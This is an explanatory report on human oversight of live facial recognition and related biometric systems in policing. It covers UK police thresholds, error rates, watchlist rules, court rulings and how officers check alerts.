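# Human control over biometric and behaviour-recognition systems in deployment

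## How recognition systems reach a result and where people can intervene

Biometric systems automatically recognise people from measurements of their bodies or habits, such as the face, the voice or the way they walk. Behaviour-recognition systems use similar recordings to detect actions, such as a fall or a fight, rather than identities. Police forces, border agencies, shops and employers use both kinds of system. Police cameras in England and Wales scanned 4.6 million faces live in 2024, and forces ran 252,798 searches on images from past incidents, according to POST, the office that briefs the UK Parliament on science and technology.

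Human control over a biometric or behaviour-recognition system means that people set its purpose and limits, decide whether anyone acts on its results, have the information, time and authority to reject those results, and can stop the system. Whether a deployment meets this definition depends on where in the process people can intervene.

### One passer-by, one camera

By the time a woman on a shopping street walks towards a police camera, people have already made several decisions that affect her. An authorising officer has approved the deployment. This is usually a superintendent or above, according to the College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), the official glossary for police in England and Wales. Someone has built the watchlist, the set of people the system is told to look for. Someone has also chosen where to put the camera, which matters because each camera can cover only a limited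 width. Face recognition needs a minimum number of pixels between the eyes. By the arithmetic in OSAC's *Framework for Implementing Passive Live Facial Recognition* (2024), guidance from a US forensic-science body, a two-megapixel camera that must capture 80 pixels between the eyes covers a strip only 1.53 metres wide.

When she enters the strip, software automatically finds her face in the video and converts it into a template, a set of numbers that represents its features. It compares her template with those of the people on the watchlist and gives each comparison a similarity score. If no score exceeds the threshold, the software deletes her image and template at once, at least in the design that OSAC recommends, though the video itself may be kept under separate rules. For nearly everyone who walks past, the process ends there, and no police officer looks at the result.

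If a score exceeds the threshold, the software alerts the operator. The alert shows the person's face beside the watchlist photograph and, ideally, the whole video frame with bystanders' faces blacked out, which helps officers find the person in the crowd. A setting that somebody chose beforehand determines whether the software sends the first image that exceeds the threshold or follows the person across the camera's view and sends the highest-scoring one. The second option usually gives the operator a better picture for checking, but the picture arrives later, when the person may be almost out of reach.

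Under the College of Policing's scheme, an engagement officer in the street decides, with the operator's help, whether to approach the person flagged. The officer has to allow for factors such as glare, a head covering or the quirks of the algorithm. If the operator dismisses the alert on sight, the police record a false alert. If an officer stops the person first and finds that they are somebody else, the police record a confirmed false alert. These records are less reliable than they look. OSAC points out that an operator may reject a correct alert, and in live use nobody knows the true answer.

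People can make decisions at four points. Before a person reaches the camera, they set the system's purpose, watchlist, site and alert threshold. The system then goes from camera image to alert without any human decision. People can decide again when the alert appears, when an officer faces the person, and when someone later reviews the deployment and continues, changes or ends it.

### What a score means

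Two biometric samples, such as two photographs of one face, are never identical, as the World Bank explains in a primer on identity systems. A recognition system therefore can't check for an exact match, as it would with a password. Instead, it calculates a similarity score, which measures how alike the samples are, and reports a match or raises an alert if the score is above a set threshold.

Each algorithm has its own scale, and the score is not the probability that both samples come from one person. Some British police systems use a threshold of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, but this does not mean a 60 per cent chance of a match. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) had to set a separate threshold for each of the four commercial face algorithms they compared in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, based on the error rate each threshold produced. The chance that an alert is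 right also depends on how likely it was that a listed person would come down the street at all, which the score does not include.

Error rates come in two forms that people often confuse. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that the system wrongly reports as a match. The false positive identification rate is the share of people not on the watchlist who nevertheless trigger an alert when the system compares them with the whole list. Take a threshold with a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. At a gate that compares each traveller with one passport photograph, it lets through one impostor in 10,000. Move the same setting to a street with a watchlist of 1,000 people. Each passer-by now goes through 1,000 comparisons, and if these are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

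1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1000 ≈ 0.095,

or nearly one innocent passer-by in ten. Getting back to 1 in 10,000 takes a false match rate of about 1 in 10 million. This is why, as Edakoth and colleagues note, identification needs a higher threshold than verification for the same level of security.

A higher threshold lets more listed people walk past without an alert. OSAC measures these misses with the false negative identification rate, the share of passes by listed people that produce no correct alert. No setting removes both misses and false alerts, so someone has to choose how many misses to accept for fewer false alerts.

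Even when a system has a low rate of false positives, most of the alerts that reach a reviewer, the person who checks a result before anyone acts on it, can be wrong. OSAC uses illustrative rates of 70 per cent for correct alerts on listed people and 0.1 per cent for false alerts on everyone else. At these rates, if 10,000 people pass and ten of them are on the list, the system raises seven correct alerts and about ten false ones. More than half the alerts are wrong, even though the system correctly raises no alert for about 9,980 people.

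Real deployments can do far better. POST reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live systems in 2024–25 were true, with a false positive rate of 0.0003 per cent. The ten false alerts amount to about one in 200 alerts, or about one in 330,000 faces. The first ratio matters more to the person at the screen, but someone who rarely sees a false alert may stop looking for them. Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or other evidence.

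### Three tasks and five kinds of system

Verification means checking whether a person is who they claim to be. The system makes one comparison, such as between the face at a gate and the photograph in a passport. Identification means finding out who someone is by searching a database. *Demographic Bias in Biometrics* (2020), a survey of the field, describes this as a one-to-many search. A street camera system searches a short list in real time. A detective with a still from a shop's CCTV searches millions of stored faces and gets back a candidate list, a ranked set of possible matches. Lawyers use the term remote biometric identification when identification happens at a distance and without people's active involvement.

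Classification is a different task, in which software assigns what a person is doing, or what a piece of writing contains, to a category. It does not require a database of known people. The score indicates how well a recording fits a category such as "fall" or "fight".

A reviewer's options depend on whether the system is doing verification, identification or classification. In verification, the person is usually present and can produce another document. In identification, the reviewer has at least two pictures to compare. In classification, the reviewer has no reference picture, only a definition that somebody wrote, so whether a man on a bench is loitering depends partly on that definition.

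The kinds of system differ in what they measure:

- Face systems measure features of the face in an image, which current software learns from large collections of photographs.
- Gait systems measure the outline of the body or the positions of its joints over many frames, and so capture stride, rhythm and posture. They can work from behind, or at a distance where the face is a blur.
- Voice systems measure how the energy of speech spreads across frequencies from moment to moment. The pattern reflects the shape of the speaker's vocal tract as well as habits of speaking.
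- Text systems do two quite separate jobs. Some read characters from images, such as number plates, and look them up in a list, which identifies a vehicle and leaves open who is driving. Others screen writing, either for its author, through habits such as punctuation and the frequency of common words, or for threats, through its resemblance to messages that people have marked as threatening.
- Motion systems track bodies through a video and classify the movement, or apply a plain rule, for example that someone has stayed in a zone for ten minutes.

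### In, on and over the loop

Writers on automation loosely describe a person's position by reference to a "loop". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) draws a clearer distinction based on cause. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce its output without their contribution, and on the loop if the process runs by default but they can interrupt or change it. An older scale of automation has one level at which the computer acts if a human approves, and the next level gives the human a limited time to veto before the computer acts. Baum and Laux rightly argue that this single step on the scale is a change of kind. If the guard overseeing an automatic lock is absent, the door stays unlocked under the first arrangement but locks under the second.

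Whether a person is in the loop also depends on which process one means. An officer has to walk over to stop someone in the street, so a person is in the loop for the stop, but not for the scanning of faces. A police force can therefore truthfully say that a human makes every decision to stop someone, even though the machine searched millions of people without human involvement.

A person over the loop sets the rules in advance and reviews the totals afterwards. EU documents use a related term, "human in command", which *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) explains as ultimate authority over a system. Baum and Laux classify both jobs as forms of "on the loop", one anticipatory and the other delayed. A separate name is still useful because neither job can change an individual result, since the rules are set before it and the review happens after it has taken effect. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026)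 gives a hospital example in which the positions are nested. A radiologist overrides one wrong reading, a governance committee restricts the tool to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead suspends it.

A whole system is rarely automatic or manual throughout. Edakoth and colleagues describe a framework, which Howard and others published in 2023, that sets a level of automation separately for each of five subsystems: data capture, signal processing, data storage, comparison and decision. Three common deployments look like this:

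| Subsystem | Live street camera | Police search after a crime | Automatic passport gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data capture | Automatic, for every face in view | Officers collect and submit an image | Automatic, once the traveller steps up |
| Signal processing | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Data storage | People build the watchlist; software deletes non-matches | People maintain a database of known faces | The passport already holds the photograph |
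| Comparison | Automatic, one to many | Automatic, one to many | Automatic, one to one |
| Decision | Operator and officer | Operator checks the list, investigators decide what to do | The gate opens by itself; staff deal with refusals |

The comparison is automatic in every column. The gate is an autonomous deployment, meaning that the result takes effect (a gate opens, access is refused, an alert goes out) before any person has checked it. An alert has taken effect if it goes straight to every guard in the building, but not if it has reached only its reviewer.

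### A working test of control

Knowing that a person sits somewhere in the chain does not settle much. The law firm DLA Piper describes governance documents that put someone "in the loop" while the real workflow leaves that person short of time and information. EDPS (2026), the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions, likewise holds in a checklist on automated decisions that the effectiveness of oversight depends heavily on its design and practice. A more useful test puts four questions to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system:

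1. Who sets the purpose?
2. Who may act on a result?
3. Does that person have the information, time and authority to reject it?
4. Who can stop the system?

Operators' authority includes being able to use it without being punished. Fox Rothschild's *effective human oversight of automated decision making systems* (2025), a summary of earlier EDPS work, lists the ability to act "without fear of repercussions" among the things operators need.

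*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offers a related philosophical test. It sets out two necessary conditions for such control, chiefly with autonomous weapons in mind. The first, tracking, requires a system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts of its surroundings. The paper illustrates a failure with an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies very well but was found to rely on the snow in the background. A behaviour system that flags "aggression" but responds to crowding would fail in the same way, and its operators might not notice for months. The question about purpose matters here because a system has no settled reasons to track until somebody has said what it is for.

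Tracing, the second condition, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system who can understand its capabilities and effects, and who can also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. The same person must meet both requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a machine's limits but do not feel responsible for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the machine, so neither satisfies the condition. The same gap could also arise between a software vendor and a police force.

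The question about information, time and authority is meant to identify arrangements that only seem to meet the tracing condition. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, discuss a reviewer who goes through three hundred of an AI agent's proposals a day and approves its freezes on customers' accounts. They borrow Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for such a person, who takes the blame for a failure without having had the information or authority to prevent it, and conclude that the arrangement does not meet the condition.

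Neither condition requires a person to approve every result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open the possibility that a highly autonomous system could remain under control if people understand it and have properly constrained its use. A passport gate might therefore pass the working test because of who set its rules and who can close it, even though nobody looks at each traveller. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that control does not make a purpose good. For example, a government that carefully checks each alert has its system well under control even if it has put peaceful protesters on the watchlist.

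Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, raises a difficulty for both conditions, which is that the reasons in a case do not always favour one course of action. A middling-quality alert for a minor offence on a crowded street may be such a case. Two competent officers could look at the same pair of faces and reasonably act differently, so the acceptance or rejection of an alert is weak evidence by itself about whether anyone was in control.

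## Decisions made before a system is switched on

Before an officer sees an alert, other people have decided the system's purpose, watchlist, site and threshold. London is an unusually well-documented example. The Metropolitan Police (the Met) adopted a new policy on live facial recognition on 11 September 2024, and a court challenge has since made public much of the detail of how it works.

### Purpose, list and place in London

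A London deployment has to meet six conditions, which Holgate and Farbey (2026), in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, the High Court judgment on the policy, set out in full. It must serve a permitted use, follow the rules on who may be listed, follow separate rules on watchlist photographs, take place at a permitted location, have the approval of an authorising officer who finds it proportionate, and be visible to the public. The first, second and fourth conditions depend on one another:

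| Permitted use | Who may be on the watchlist | Where cameras may go |
|---|---|---|
| Hotspots, either for crime or for missing people | For crime: suspects in the types of offence identified for that hotspot, suspects in serious crime, people wanted by the courts, people under certain court orders, and offenders under public-protection supervision. For missing people: everyone the Met is seeking as missing | The hotspot, or an access route within about 300 metres |
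| Protective security at critical national infrastructure, or at public events where intelligence points to a threat | Nine categories, including people with terrorism convictions and suspects in offences that threaten public safety | Within about 300 metres of the site, or near its closest transport links |
| Specific intelligence that a particular person is likely to be at a place | Suspects in serious crime, people wanted by the courts, supervised offenders, missing or vulnerable people and, for limited reasons, victims of serious crime | That place |

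Big Brother Watch, the campaign group behind the court challenge, credits the case with narrowing the Met's watchlist. According to the group's *The fight against facial recognition isn't over*, the new policy dropped broad categories for people at "risk of harm", victims, and associates of other listed people. The Met may still list vulnerable people and victims of serious crime when specific intelligence suggests they will be near the cameras.

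Other British agencies have chosen narrower purposes. Immigration Enforcement's *IE Facial Recognition Policy* covers people at specified ports who are returning in breach of a deportation order or are wanted on warrant for an immigration-related crime. The agency also requires written authority from a middle-ranking civil servant seven days ahead. The Met's hotspot rule, by comparison, covers eleven categories of offence, from terrorism to theft, and the authorising officer chooses which apply to a given place.

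That hotspot rule was the part of the policy the claimants attacked. The Met divides London into a fixed grid of hexagons with 200-metre sides, each covering about ten hectares. It scores each hexagon on the number of crimes there over three years, the harm those crimes did as measured by the Cambridge Crime Harm Index, and the number of days on which crimes occurred. It then weights the result by the scores of the surrounding hexagons, so that a cluster of robberies just over a boundary still counts. A hexagon is a crime hotspot if its crime rate, or the speed at which that rate is rising, is in the top quarter for the local police command.

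Because the comparison is local, even the quietest command in London has hotspots. The two sides disagreed about how much of the city this opens to cameras. Lindsey Chiswick, the Met's director of performance and insight, told the court that hotspots cover 25 per cent of London, and that the parts where a camera could physically stand cover 7.6 per cent. Martin Utley, a professor of operational research instructed by the claimants, first estimated 85 per cent with access routes included, then 62 per cent when he looked only at roads and paths. These figures partly measure different things, since the 7.6 per cent is a share of all land and the 62 per cent appears to be a share of road space.

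A place on the map does not settle the matter. An officer must apply in writing, name the main types of offence in the hotspot, and supply assessments of the likely effects on the community, on equality and on data protection. The authorising officer then considers proportionality in three stages:

1. Is the deployment likely to achieve a permitted objective, and what evidence shows this?
2. Could the police achieve the objective by a less intrusive method?
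3. Does the deployment strike a fair balance between its benefits and its interference with the rights of everyone it affects?

The authorising officer must refuse a deployment that is not proportionate. Hospitals, places of worship, polling stations and schools count as sensitive locations. The officer must also consider whether cameras would deter people from joining a protest. The more people a deployment affects, the harder it is to justify. These requirements are demanding on paper, but the authorising officer belongs to the same force as the officer who applies for the deployment.

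The Met must delete each watchlist as soon as reasonably practicable, and in any event within 24 hours. The next deployment therefore needs a new list, and somebody should decide again who belongs on it. This may not always happen. Met records for 2023 and 2024 include watchlists of identical size. Because each held 10,000 to 17,000 names, Holgate and Farbey accepted that the matches were hard to explain as coincidence and that the force may have used one list in two places. Most of that period predates the new policy, but the deletion rule alone would not prevent the practice, since staff could rebuild the same list from the same records the next morning without reconsidering any of the names.

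### Two court tests

Judges in England and Wales have twice examined decisions made before a system is switched on. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition was not "in accordance with the law", a standard that Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights sets for any interference with private life. A rule meets this standard if people can find it, understand it and broadly foresee its effects, and if it does not leave decisions to the will of whoever applies it. More intrusive powers require more precise rules.

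The South Wales rules did not adequately limit who could be put on a watchlist or where facial recognition could be used. The force could list "other persons where intelligence is required", which the court found too subjective, and none of its documents contained criteria for choosing a location. Officers made these decisions, but no rule set out for them or the public what the decisions should depend on. The court did approve of the automatic and almost instantaneous deletion of unmatched faces, which it regarded as crucial.

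Ed Bridges, who brought the case, lost on proportionality. The court considered the effect on privacy negligible for a passer-by who is neither on a watchlist nor stopped. It did not accept that the number of people affected gave that effect more weight.

The second case tested the London policy. Shaun Thompson, a community worker whom the Met's system had mistaken for his brother, brought it with Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch. They argued that the policy still let the police put cameras in almost any crowded place. On 21 April 2026 the High Court dismissed the claim. The judges, Holgate and Farbey, held that the rules on purpose, list and location work together, and that the proportionality decision further constrains all of them. They also held that officers under these rules could not choose arbitrarily.

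The policy allows "operational experience" as a ground for identifying a hotspot, alongside crime data and intelligence. The claimants argued that this term was too vague. The judges read it as the force's accumulated knowledge, applied to a specific question about crime rates, and distinguished it from one officer's hunch.

The other concerned the link between the people on a list and the place where it is used. The Met can look in north-east London for someone who lives and offends in the south-west. Its barrister accepted that people in three of the five crime-hotspot categories (suspects in serious crime, people wanted by the courts and supervised offenders) need no connection with the location. The judges replied that if a list can be used to locate some people, adding others does not change the intrusion on innocent people.

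That is doubtful as a description of the technology, because a longer list produces more false alerts. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023), a test of the Met's software by the UK's National Physical Laboratory, put the false positive identification rate at about 1 in 60,000 with 1,000 names on the list and 1 in 6,000 with 10,000. The difference may not affect whether the policy is foreseeable, which was the question before the court, but it does affect how many people the police approach by mistake.

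The judgment also leaves several questions open. The claimants did not argue that the Met's use of the technology was disproportionate, so the judges did not rule on that, and the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) expressly says it is not concerned with the merits of facial recognition as a policing tool. William Page, a legal academic writing for Inforrm, adds three more open questions: discrimination, which was argued only faintly; the reuse of watchlists, on which the judges could reach no conclusion; and permanent cameras, about which they declined to speculate. The Met has meanwhile announced that it will mount cameras on structures such as lampposts in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

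Thompson said in Big Brother Watch's *Responding to today’s judgment*, on the day of the ruling, that he would appeal. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no reports that the Court of Appeal has heard the case or given it permission to proceed.

### How many alerts will be right

Neither case turned on the threshold, although it strongly affects how many people officers approach by mistake. Its effect depends on the crowd, and the arithmetic is short. Suppose that *n* people pass the camera and a share *p* of them are on the watchlist. Let *t* be the true positive identification rate, the share of passes by listed people that produce a correct alert, and let *f* be the false positive identification rate. Then

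correct alerts = *n* × *p* × *t*

false alerts = *n* × (1 − *p*) × *f*

and, after dividing the correct alerts by all alerts,

share of alerts that are correct = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The number of passers-by, *n*, cancels out. A bigger crowd produces more correct alerts and more false ones, but the share that are correct depends only on the two error rates and the proportion of passers-by who are on the list.

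The National Physical Laboratory measured how often the Met's system, NEC's NeoFace, recognised people correctly and how often it raised false alerts. In the summer of 2022 it sent about 400 recruits, who were police cadets and extras from acting agencies, through the crowds at five real deployments in London and Cardiff. Staff scanned a barcode on each recruit's badge at every pass to record who had walked by and when. The laboratory later replayed the video against about 178,000 custody photographs, adding the recruits' own photographs to measure correct recognitions and leaving them out to count false alerts. Each measurement used about 4,000 passes.

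Mansfield reports that, at a threshold of 0.60, the system recognised listed recruits on 85 per cent of passes and raised ten false alerts. The false-alert rate was 0.25 per cent, which scales down to 0.014 per cent for a more realistic list of 10,000 names. Looser settings for detecting faces raised the recognition rate to 89 per cent and the scaled false-alert rate to 0.017 per cent. With the original settings and a threshold of 0.64, the system recognised listed recruits on 79 per cent of passes and raised no false alerts.

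The true rate of false matches could be above zero even though none occurred in 4,000 trials. A common rule of thumb is that if something never happens in *n* independent trials, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*. The upper limit here is therefore 0.075 per cent, or roughly 0.004 per cent for a list of 10,000, which is about the limit the laboratory reports. The real limit could be higher, because the same few hundred people walked past repeatedly and some faces are much more prone to false matches than others.

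The table applies the rates to two crowds of 100,000 people and a watchlist of 10,000 names. It uses the same face-detection settings for both thresholds, and the figures are averages expected over many such crowds.

| Listed people in the crowd | Threshold | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 85 | 14 | 86% |
| 100 | 0.64 | 79 | Up to 4 | At least 95% |
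| 1 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 14 | 6% |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.79 | Up to 4 | At least 16% |

At a threshold of 0.60, about six in seven of the software's alerts are correct in the first crowd, compared with about one in seventeen in the second. Raising the threshold to 0.64 would prevent at least ten false alerts in either crowd. In the first, the police would miss six more listed people, while in the second they would run an extra 6 per cent chance of missing the one person they were looking for. Whether the higher threshold is better depends on who the listed people are. A force might reasonably accept more false alerts to find a missing child than to find a shoplifter.

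The choice of site matters at least as much as the threshold. At these rates, raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.64 at least triples the odds that an alert is correct. Moving the camera to a street where people on the watchlist are ten times as common multiplies those odds by about ten. Using the hexagon map to choose sites is therefore partly a decision about accuracy, provided that people on the watchlist do go to the hotspots. Adding people to the list who are unlikely to pass the camera lowers the odds that an alert is correct. In the first eight months of the new policy, the average London watchlist had 15,537 names, and a typical deployment identified about nine of them.

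Live results may be worse than the laboratory's because its reference photographs of the recruits were at most a day or two old, whereas a custody photograph can be years old. Crowding also lowered recognition at 0.60, from 91 per cent of passes when fewer than about 70 people a minute walked towards the camera to 85 per cent when more did.

### Who may lower the threshold

The Met has so far only raised its threshold, from 0.60 (January 2020 to June 2024) to 0.62 for less than two weeks in July 2024, and then to 0.64 from 25 July 2024. National guidance would also allow a force to lower its threshold. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) leaves it to the SRO, the senior officer responsible for a force's system, to decide what level of false alerts is acceptable given what the force uses the system for. It suggests a false positive identification rate of 0.1 per cent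 or less in most scenarios, and the SRO can ask a national police board on facial recognition for support. The College's *Live facial recognition* also requires chief officers to draw up local policies in line with the national guidance.

The first court to hear *Bridges* thought it neither necessary nor practical for the legal framework to prescribe sensitivity settings for facial recognition. The Court of Appeal reversed the result, but it objected to the rules on who could be put on a watchlist and where the cameras could be used, not to the lack of prescribed settings.

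A system can meet the 0.1 per cent guideline on average and still exceed it for one group. At a threshold of 0.56, the NEC system recognised listed people on 94 per cent of passes, with an estimated false positive identification rate of 0.065 per cent for 10,000 names, so a force could adopt that setting and stay within the guideline. But of the 33 recruits whom the system falsely matched at 0.56 against the full set of photographs, 22 were Black, although Black recruits made only 29 per cent of the passes. For a list of 10,000 that resembles the Met's, Mansfield estimated from still photographs that about 1 in 920 Black women (0.11 per cent) would trigger a false alert, compared with fewer than 1 in 10,000 white women.

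Mansfield recommended a threshold of 0.60 or above where operationally possible. The differences between ethnic groups at 0.60 were not statistically significant, but a test with so few false matches could easily miss a real difference. With the looser face-detection settings, only seven recruits had false matches at that threshold. None of them was white, although white recruits made 45 per cent of the passes.

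The National Physical Laboratory later ran a rival product on the same footage. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) found a significant imbalance between groups at a threshold of 50 on that product's own scale, but not at 55. At 50, with 18,000 names on the watchlist, the rate for the worst-affected group was above 1 in 1,000. A rule that set a minimum threshold would therefore have to name the software, and somebody would have to revise the rule whenever a force changed supplier.

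Holgate and Farbey say only that London's threshold is pre-set, and do not identify who may change it. An officer who wants to take the cameras to a new street must fill in a form, name the offences and satisfy a three-stage test. The national guidance leaves the choice of threshold to one senior officer's view of what is acceptable, although on the laboratory's figures, lowering it from 0.64 to 0.56 would multiply false alerts at least sixteenfold in every street where the cameras are used.

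## Checking live alerts in the street and in shops

Police officers in London have few live alerts to check at the threshold their force now uses. The Met ran 203 deployments between September 2024 and September 2025, and Police Professional's *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* puts the number of alerts at 2,077. That is about ten per deployment, so officers rarely have several alerts waiting. But they have little time to check each one, because the flagged person keeps walking. At an ordinary pace of 1.4 metres a second, that person covers about 40 metres in half a minute.

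### From the alert to the stop

British Transport Police, which covers Britain's railways, sets out its check in its *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026). As in the national scheme, an engagement officer compares the captured face with the watchlist photograph and decides, with the operator's help, whether to respond. The officer may be in uniform or plain clothes. The operator logs all alerts, and after speaking to someone the officer must tell the operator what happened. The operator relies on this report to learn which alerts were wrong.

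The Met divides the work in much the same way. Its software blurs faces in the live footage unless they trigger an alert, so operators can't pick out passers-by on their own initiative. *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, Western Australian Police Force's public page on a trial that ended in October 2026, lists what officers there consider: how similar the two images are, the similarity score, and environmental and technical factors. The score may help with a borderline alert, but it also shows officers the software's rating while they are supposed to be forming their own view.

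An officer can ignore the alert, keep the person in sight while someone looks again, or stop them. The written rules favour a stop, so an officer who follows them needs a reason to let someone walk on. The Met's policy, which Holgate and Farbey quote, says that an alert must not automatically lead to an engagement, the police word for approaching someone, but the same paragraph says the "general expectation" is that officers will engage, subject to their own assessment. The railway policy contains both provisions too.

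Neither force treats an alert alone as grounds for arrest, search or detention. Officers may ask questions, but people don't have to answer unless they are reasonably suspected of involvement in a crime. Computer Weekly's *How police live facial recognition subtly reconfigures suspicion* describes a 2025 paper by the academics Karen Yeung and Wenlong Li, who argue that an alert alone does not supply that suspicion. The railway policy states that refusing to give a name is not a crime in itself. Both forces make an exception for people who won't cooperate. An officer who honestly believes it necessary may arrest or detain them first and finish the checks afterwards. The exception is hard on anyone the system has wrongly matched, because an innocent person who objects to being stopped can look much like a wanted person trying to get away.

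From October 2025 to March 2026, the Metropolitan Police ran a pilot in Croydon, south London, with cameras on lampposts and other street furniture at the two ends of the high street. Staff monitored the feeds remotely, and the force switched the cameras on only when specialist officers and neighbourhood teams were nearby. The force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports 173 arrests in 24 operations. More than 470,000 people walked past, and there was one false alert, which ended after a "brief interaction" with officers. An arrest every 35 minutes implies about 100 hours of scanning, at nearly 80 faces a minute. Remote operators can't look out of a van to check the person themselves, so they must tell the officer on the street about any doubts before the officer approaches the passer-by.

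### Errors per face and errors per alert

In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police's cameras scanned 3,147,436 faces, and ten of the 2,077 alerts were false. Officers did not stop four of the ten people wrongly flagged, according to the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). They spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each and arrested none. The deployments led to 962 arrests.

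The railway pilot, which began at London stations in February 2026, had a very different result. By June the cameras had scanned over 330,000 faces and produced one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Results from Essex Police, reported in Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* (2025), and from Western Australia's police, published on the force's own page, help to explain the contrast.

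| Deployment | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | Faces per false alert | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, September 2024 to September 2025 | 3,147,436 | 2,077 | 10 | About 315,000 | 0.5% |
| Essex, October 2023 to February 2025 | 383,356 | 61 | 1 | About 383,000 | 1.6% |
| Western Australia, June to October 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | About 153,000 | 3.1% |
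| London railway stations, February to June 2026 | Over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | Over 330,000 | 100% |

The railway pilot produced about as many false alerts per face scanned as the London street deployments. But only about 0.5 per cent of the London alerts were wrong, while all of the railway alerts were. The difference comes from the number of correct alerts, which, as the earlier formula shows, depends largely on how many people on the watchlist walk past. At the Met's rate, the railway pilot's 330,000 faces would have produced about 217 correct alerts.

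The railway force uses shorter watchlists than the Met, typically several hundred to a few thousand people, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Essex got 60 correct alerts with only 1,322 people on all its lists combined. Either few of the people on the railway lists went through those stations, or the cameras missed them, and the totals don't show which. A single false alert is also weak evidence about the error rate, since the railway result is compatible with a true rate as high as one in 60,000 faces. British Transport Police has since extended the trial to more stations, with the support of Transport for London.

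Western Australia's police publish their error rate as 0.00065 per cent, which is nine false alerts divided by all the faces scanned. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion piece written when eight of 209 alerts had been false, reasonably recommends that forces also report errors as a share of alerts. About one alert in 32 was false by the end of the trial.

Fewer than half of the 2,067 correct alerts in London led to an arrest (962). Many watchlist entries concern people under court orders, and an officer who stops one of them has to confirm the face and then judge whether the person is keeping to the conditions. In Lewisham in July 2025, officers making such a stop found that a registered sex offender was using a private browsing application, and he went to prison for 20 months.

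The most informative figure on human checking in London is the number of people officers did not stop after a false alert, which was four out of ten. The first look at the screen therefore caught at most four of the ten errors. The other six people learned of the mistake from a police officer. Holgate and Farbey count twelve false alerts over a slightly longer period, to 10 October 2025, and again only four led to no engagement.

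Eight of the ten people falsely flagged were black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The Met replied that the sample was very small and that the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether that is right depends on how many of the people scanned were black. The probability of eight or more of ten false alerts falling on black people by chance would be about one in eighty if two in five of those scanned were black, and about one in eighteen if half were. The Met's reply is therefore plausible only if close to half were black. Almost half of the 2025 deployments were in wards with a larger black population than the London average, according to the South East Londoner, a local news site. Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch told the site that the make-up of the watchlist also matters. If the list includes many black faces, black passers-by are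 more likely to be falsely matched, even if the software itself is unbiased.

### The trials of 2018 and 2019

The fullest account of how officers handle alerts, though now old, is Fussey and Murray's *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (2019). They observed six of the Met's ten trial deployments from start to finish, sitting in the control room, talking to officers in the street and attending briefings. The alert threshold was 0.55, well below today's 0.64.

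The software produced 42 alerts that could be analysed. Officers rejected 16 and believed 26. They lost four of those 26 people in the crowd and stopped the other 22. Identity checks showed that 14 of the 22 were the wrong person and eight were the right one.

So the check helped, but not by enough. If all 16 rejected alerts were wrong, the police would have been right about 21 per cent of the time had they stopped everyone flagged (eight in 38, leaving out the four they lost). After the check they were right about 36 per cent of the time. The journalist Tony Thompson (2019) reported in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* that the Met attacked the findings. The headline error rate of 81 per cent was certainly harsh, because it counts every alert that officers rejected, and every person they lost in the crowd, as an error by the machine.

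Fussey and Murray saw what they call a "presumption to intervene". No officer overruled the software until midway through the third deployment they watched. When officers in the control van disagreed about an alert, intervening became the usual practice. Sometimes they radioed a description to the street team while still discussing the match, to avoid losing sight of the person. That may have been sensible, but the street team tried to stop the person every time, even when the officers in the van eventually decided that the match was not credible. A clear distinction between "watch this person" and "stop this person" would have helped.

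Officers heard in briefings that an alert was never enough to confirm an identity, but at one briefing they also heard that the system was "100% effective" at spotting people whose details had been loaded into it.

In Romford, in February 2019, some street officers carried handheld devices that received each alert at the same moment as the team in the van. This was meant to add a second check, but the street officers never rejected a stop that the team wanted, and they frequently made stops that the team had decided against. At least five times that day, the street officers made the decisive choice, and in three of the five they stopped the wrong person.

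The other two stops led to arrests, though officers in the van had judged one of the alerts not credible. Similarly, in Soho two months earlier, officers in the van were starting to think an alert was wrong, because the two faces seemed to differ in age, when they learned that a colleague had already stopped the man and found that he was wanted. It was the only verified match of the day. Officers can also be wrong when they reject an alert, and usually nobody finds out, because the person has gone.

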